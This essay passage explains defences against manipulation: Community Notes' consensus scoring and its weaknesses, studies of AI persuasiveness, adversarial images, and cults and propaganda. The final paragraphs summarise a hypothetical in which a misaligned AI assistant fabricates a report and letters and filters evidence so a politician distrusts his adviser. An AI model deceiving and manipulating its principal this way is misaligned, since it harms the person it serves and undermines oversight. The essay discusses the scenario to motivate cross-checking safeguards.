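The social media site X uses a different safeguard in its Community Notes system. Volunteers write short corrections to misleading posts, and other volunteers rate these notes as helpful, somewhat helpful or not helpful. A note appears publicly only if people who usually disagree with each other find it helpful. Meta, TikTok and Google now have similar systems.

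Selvam, Baxter and colleagues (2026), in *Gaming Consensus*, explain the formula at the centre of X's version. It scores the three ratings as 1, 0.5 and 0, and predicts each one like this:

rating = overall average + rater's generosity + note's quality + (rater's viewpoint × note's slant)

The program receives no information about raters' politics. It works out all these values together by finding the ones that best fit everyone's past ratings, with a small penalty for extreme values. It publishes a note if the note's quality score is above a threshold, typically 0.40.

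Suppose 900 raters from one political camp call a note helpful and 100 from the opposite camp call it unhelpful. A majority vote would publish the note with 90% support. In a simplified version of the formula with only these two camps, a middling quality score and a strong political slant fit the ratings perfectly, so the note would stay hidden even if another 9,000 raters from the first camp called it helpful.

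This makes the rule harder to manipulate than a majority vote. An attacker needs accounts that the program places in opposing camps, because even a thousand accounts that all behave like members of one camp would help little. Selvam and colleagues showed that an attacker could get accounts placed in opposing camps by giving each a suitable rating history before they all support the same note. Among notes with at least ten ratings and a quality score below the median, they estimate that fewer than ten coordinated ratings could have pushed up to 10.7% of the notes over the threshold.

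That figure comes from a calculation on past data rather than a real attack. It covers only the central formula, not X's other defences against coordinated accounts, and X has since added protection against this method. Four of the seven researchers work on Community Notes, so they know the system well but also have an interest in its reputation.

### The cost of needing both sides

A rule that requires both sides to agree gives each side a veto. An attacker may therefore find it easier to block a correction than to publish a false one. Truong, Wu and colleagues (2025) ran X's published code on simulated ratings in *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation*. When about 12% of raters always marked down the notes they thought helpful, the program published none of the genuinely helpful notes. Even when every rater was honest, it left more than 40% of them unpublished under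 realistic conditions. The exact numbers depend on how Truong and colleagues modelled the raters.

Something like this veto may have blocked corrections after the Los Angeles mayoral primary in June 2026. Posts on X falsely claimed that Spencer Pratt, a conservative candidate, had received none of the 24,000 votes in one update. An automated news feed had added some candidates' votes a minute before it added his, and he had received 21,870 votes, more than either of his main rivals. According to *Why X's Community Notes is Struggling to Factcheck the LA Mayoral Election* (2026), volunteers and AI programs wrote more than 50 notes correcting the claim, and plenty of people rated them, but none was published. One post making the claim had 4.6 million views.

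In October 2026, the media watchdog NewsGuard examined 189 posts that made false claims about the coming American midterm elections and found notes on only 13 (IBTimes UK, *Elon Musk's X 'Failed' to Flag 93% of False US Midterm Claims*, 2026). Election claims are probably the hardest test for a system that depends on agreement between political opponents, so it may do better on other subjects.

Notes also tend to arrive late. Truong and colleagues cite research showing that X published 8.3% of the notes people submitted between 2021 and early 2025, after an average delay of 26 hours. A study of 237,180 posts and their reposts, quoted in Engadget's *Elon Musk says X will DM you about posts* (2026), found that notes generally reduce a post's spread once they appear, but often come too late for the early stage, when it spreads fastest.

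AI programs now write many of the notes, but people still rate them. *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (2026) reports that the programs increased the number of notes shown by 86%, mostly on posts for which no person had proposed one. *I Built an AI Bot to Fact-Check the Midterms* describes one such program, whose developer found that writing an accurate and neutral correction did not guarantee that raters would approve it.

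### Can AI out-argue the experts?

In June 2026, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues reported in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* that AI systems were better than skilled people at changing minds in text conversations. Participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it with a person or an AI system without being told which, and rated it again. The table shows the average movement towards the persuader's side, compared with people who had chatted about something unrelated.

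| Persuader | Movement in points |
| --- | --- |
| Randomly recruited people | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters, including four world champions | 8.3 |
| The same debaters after about eight hours of coaching | 9.7 |
| AI systems | about 13 |

In a separate experiment, participants could give some of a £1 bonus to charity. Compared with an unrelated chat, AI raised the average donation by 21 pence and professional canvassers raised it by 7 pence.

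The AI's advantage seems to come from how much information it can provide. Its replies averaged 294 words and appeared almost at once, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to similar speed and length, it did no better than the coached debaters.

Without those limits, the AI made about 37 factual claims per conversation, or two to three a minute. Few people could check claims that fast. Participants were also poor at noticing false claims. The share of a persuader's claims that were false barely correlated with whether participants felt their partner had lied (a correlation of 0.05), and false claims were about as persuasive as true ones.

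Someone who suspects a persuader of using this technique could stop the conversation and look up the two or three claims that matter most. Nobody in the study tried this, but the results with the slower AI suggest that it is worth interrupting the flood of claims.

The effect also weakened over time. When participants answered again five to ten months later, the AI's influence had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' from 7.3 to 0.4. Delaying a decision may therefore help, although the study doesn't show how much of the effect remains after a day or a week. The conversations typically lasted 14 minutes, and most people outside a paid study don't spend that long discussing policy with a stranger.

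### Would a friend see through it?

Suppose a message has convinced someone, and she shows it to a friend before acting on it. If the message relies on something particular to her, such as guilt about a neglected parent, the friend may find it strange. But a message that would convince most people will probably convince the friend too.

The difference grows with each person she asks, as it does with the payment checkers. Suppose a tailored message has a 10% chance of fooling each friend and a general one has a 60% chance. If she asks three friends who judge independently, and any of them can veto the message, they will let through 0.1% of tailored messages and 22% of general ones. These figures are invented, because researchers have rarely measured whether a message that convinces one person also convinces that person's friends.

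Researchers have measured how much more persuasive arguments become when tailored to the individual, with mixed results. In *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (2025), Salvi and colleagues found that GPT-4 clearly out-persuaded people in online debates only when it had basic facts about its opponent, such as age and political affiliation. In research published in *Science* in 2025, Hackenburg found that using personal details increased persuasion less than the way developers trained and prompted a model.

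The AI in the 2026 experiments used the same fact-heavy approach on everyone. It was more persuasive than humans on all ten policies and in 45 of the 49 groups of participants that Hackenburg and colleagues examined, which included different ages, political views and personalities. A friend with different politics is therefore unlikely to be immune. But participants moved only about 13 points out of 100 on average, and about half of those who initially opposed a policy still didn't support it after talking to the AI, so friends will often disagree about whether an argument is convincing.

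Even a very weak general influence can matter when a crowd decides. *Adversarial Examples Transfer from Machines to Humans* (Sohl-Dickstein, 2023) describes an experiment in which people saw two images, neither of a cat, and chose which looked more like one. The researchers had altered the images so that computers would classify one as a cat and the other as a truck. When the changes were hard to see, people chose the "cat" about 2 to 3% more often than chance.

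This effect is tiny for any one person. But if each person has a 52.5% chance of choosing the altered image and they all choose independently, a majority of 101 people will choose it 69% of the time, and a majority of 1,001 people 94% of the time. Combining many people's answers averages out their individual quirks but leaves the bias they share. A bias this small matters only when people would otherwise divide almost equally. If one of the images had really shown a cat, the bias would have made very little difference to the vote.

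### Cults and propaganda

Cults show both how useful outsiders can be and how a group can keep them away. In the 1970s, about a thousand members of the Peoples Temple, an American religious group, moved to Jonestown, a remote settlement in Guyana. Relatives in the United States believed the group was mistreating members and holding some against their will, and they helped persuade a congressman, Leo Ryan, to investigate in November 1978. Some members asked to leave with him. Gunmen from the group then killed Ryan and four others, and more than 900 people died that day.

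The relatives had recognised the danger, as we would expect if the group's appeal worked mainly on people under its leader's influence. But members couldn't easily talk to these relatives, and almost everyone they could ask was another member. Many had also joined as families, so the appeal had already reached the people they would normally have consulted.

Some swindlers tell a victim not to mention a payment to her family. Such a request is a good reason to consult someone else, because it suggests that the swindler expects an outsider to object. The absence of a request for secrecy is not reassuring, since a manipulator whose message fools most people has no need to hide it.

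Mass propaganda is harder to cross-check. When a government controls the newspapers and broadcasters, a person's friends hear the same message, so their agreement may not be independent confirmation. Friends who have doubts may be afraid to voice them.

Access to an outside source doesn't necessarily protect people from manipulation. Most East Germans could watch West German television, but people around Dresden could not. Kern and Hainmueller (2009), in *Opium for the Masses*, found that access to West German television made East Germans more satisfied with their government, perhaps because they watched it mostly for entertainment. The study measured satisfaction, not belief in particular lies, but it shows that people may have a second source without using it to check the first.

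A manipulated person can also pass the message on. Hackenburg and colleagues note that messages between people who know each other can be unusually effective. If she summarises an argument for a friend and says she agrees with it, he hears it from someone he trusts and knows her conclusion before he judges it, like the nurse who is told the dose before she checks it. She will get a more useful answer if she shows him the original message and asks what he thinks before giving her own opinion. It also helps to ask someone who reads different news and often disagrees with her. Community Notes applies the same idea on a larger scale.

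A capable AI system might reach everyone a person would consult. *Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive, especially absent mitigations*, a forum essay, describes a hypothetical politician whose AI assistant wants him to distrust a longtime adviser. His chief of staff mentions that the adviser has been absent lately, a think tank report criticises the adviser's record, and letters arrive from constituents about an issue the adviser said to ignore. The AI fabricated the report and some of the letters, and it chooses which evidence the politician sees, so most of his seemingly separate sources trace back to the AI.

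The essay deliberately assumes AI systems far more capable than people and a government that takes no precautions. Like Drexler, it recommends limiting what AI systems can share and letting systems with conflicting goals expose each other. More simply, the politician could ask the adviser. A denial would prove little, since a disloyal adviser would deny it too, but the adviser could hand over his original memos so that someone could compare them with the recommendations attributed to him in the report.
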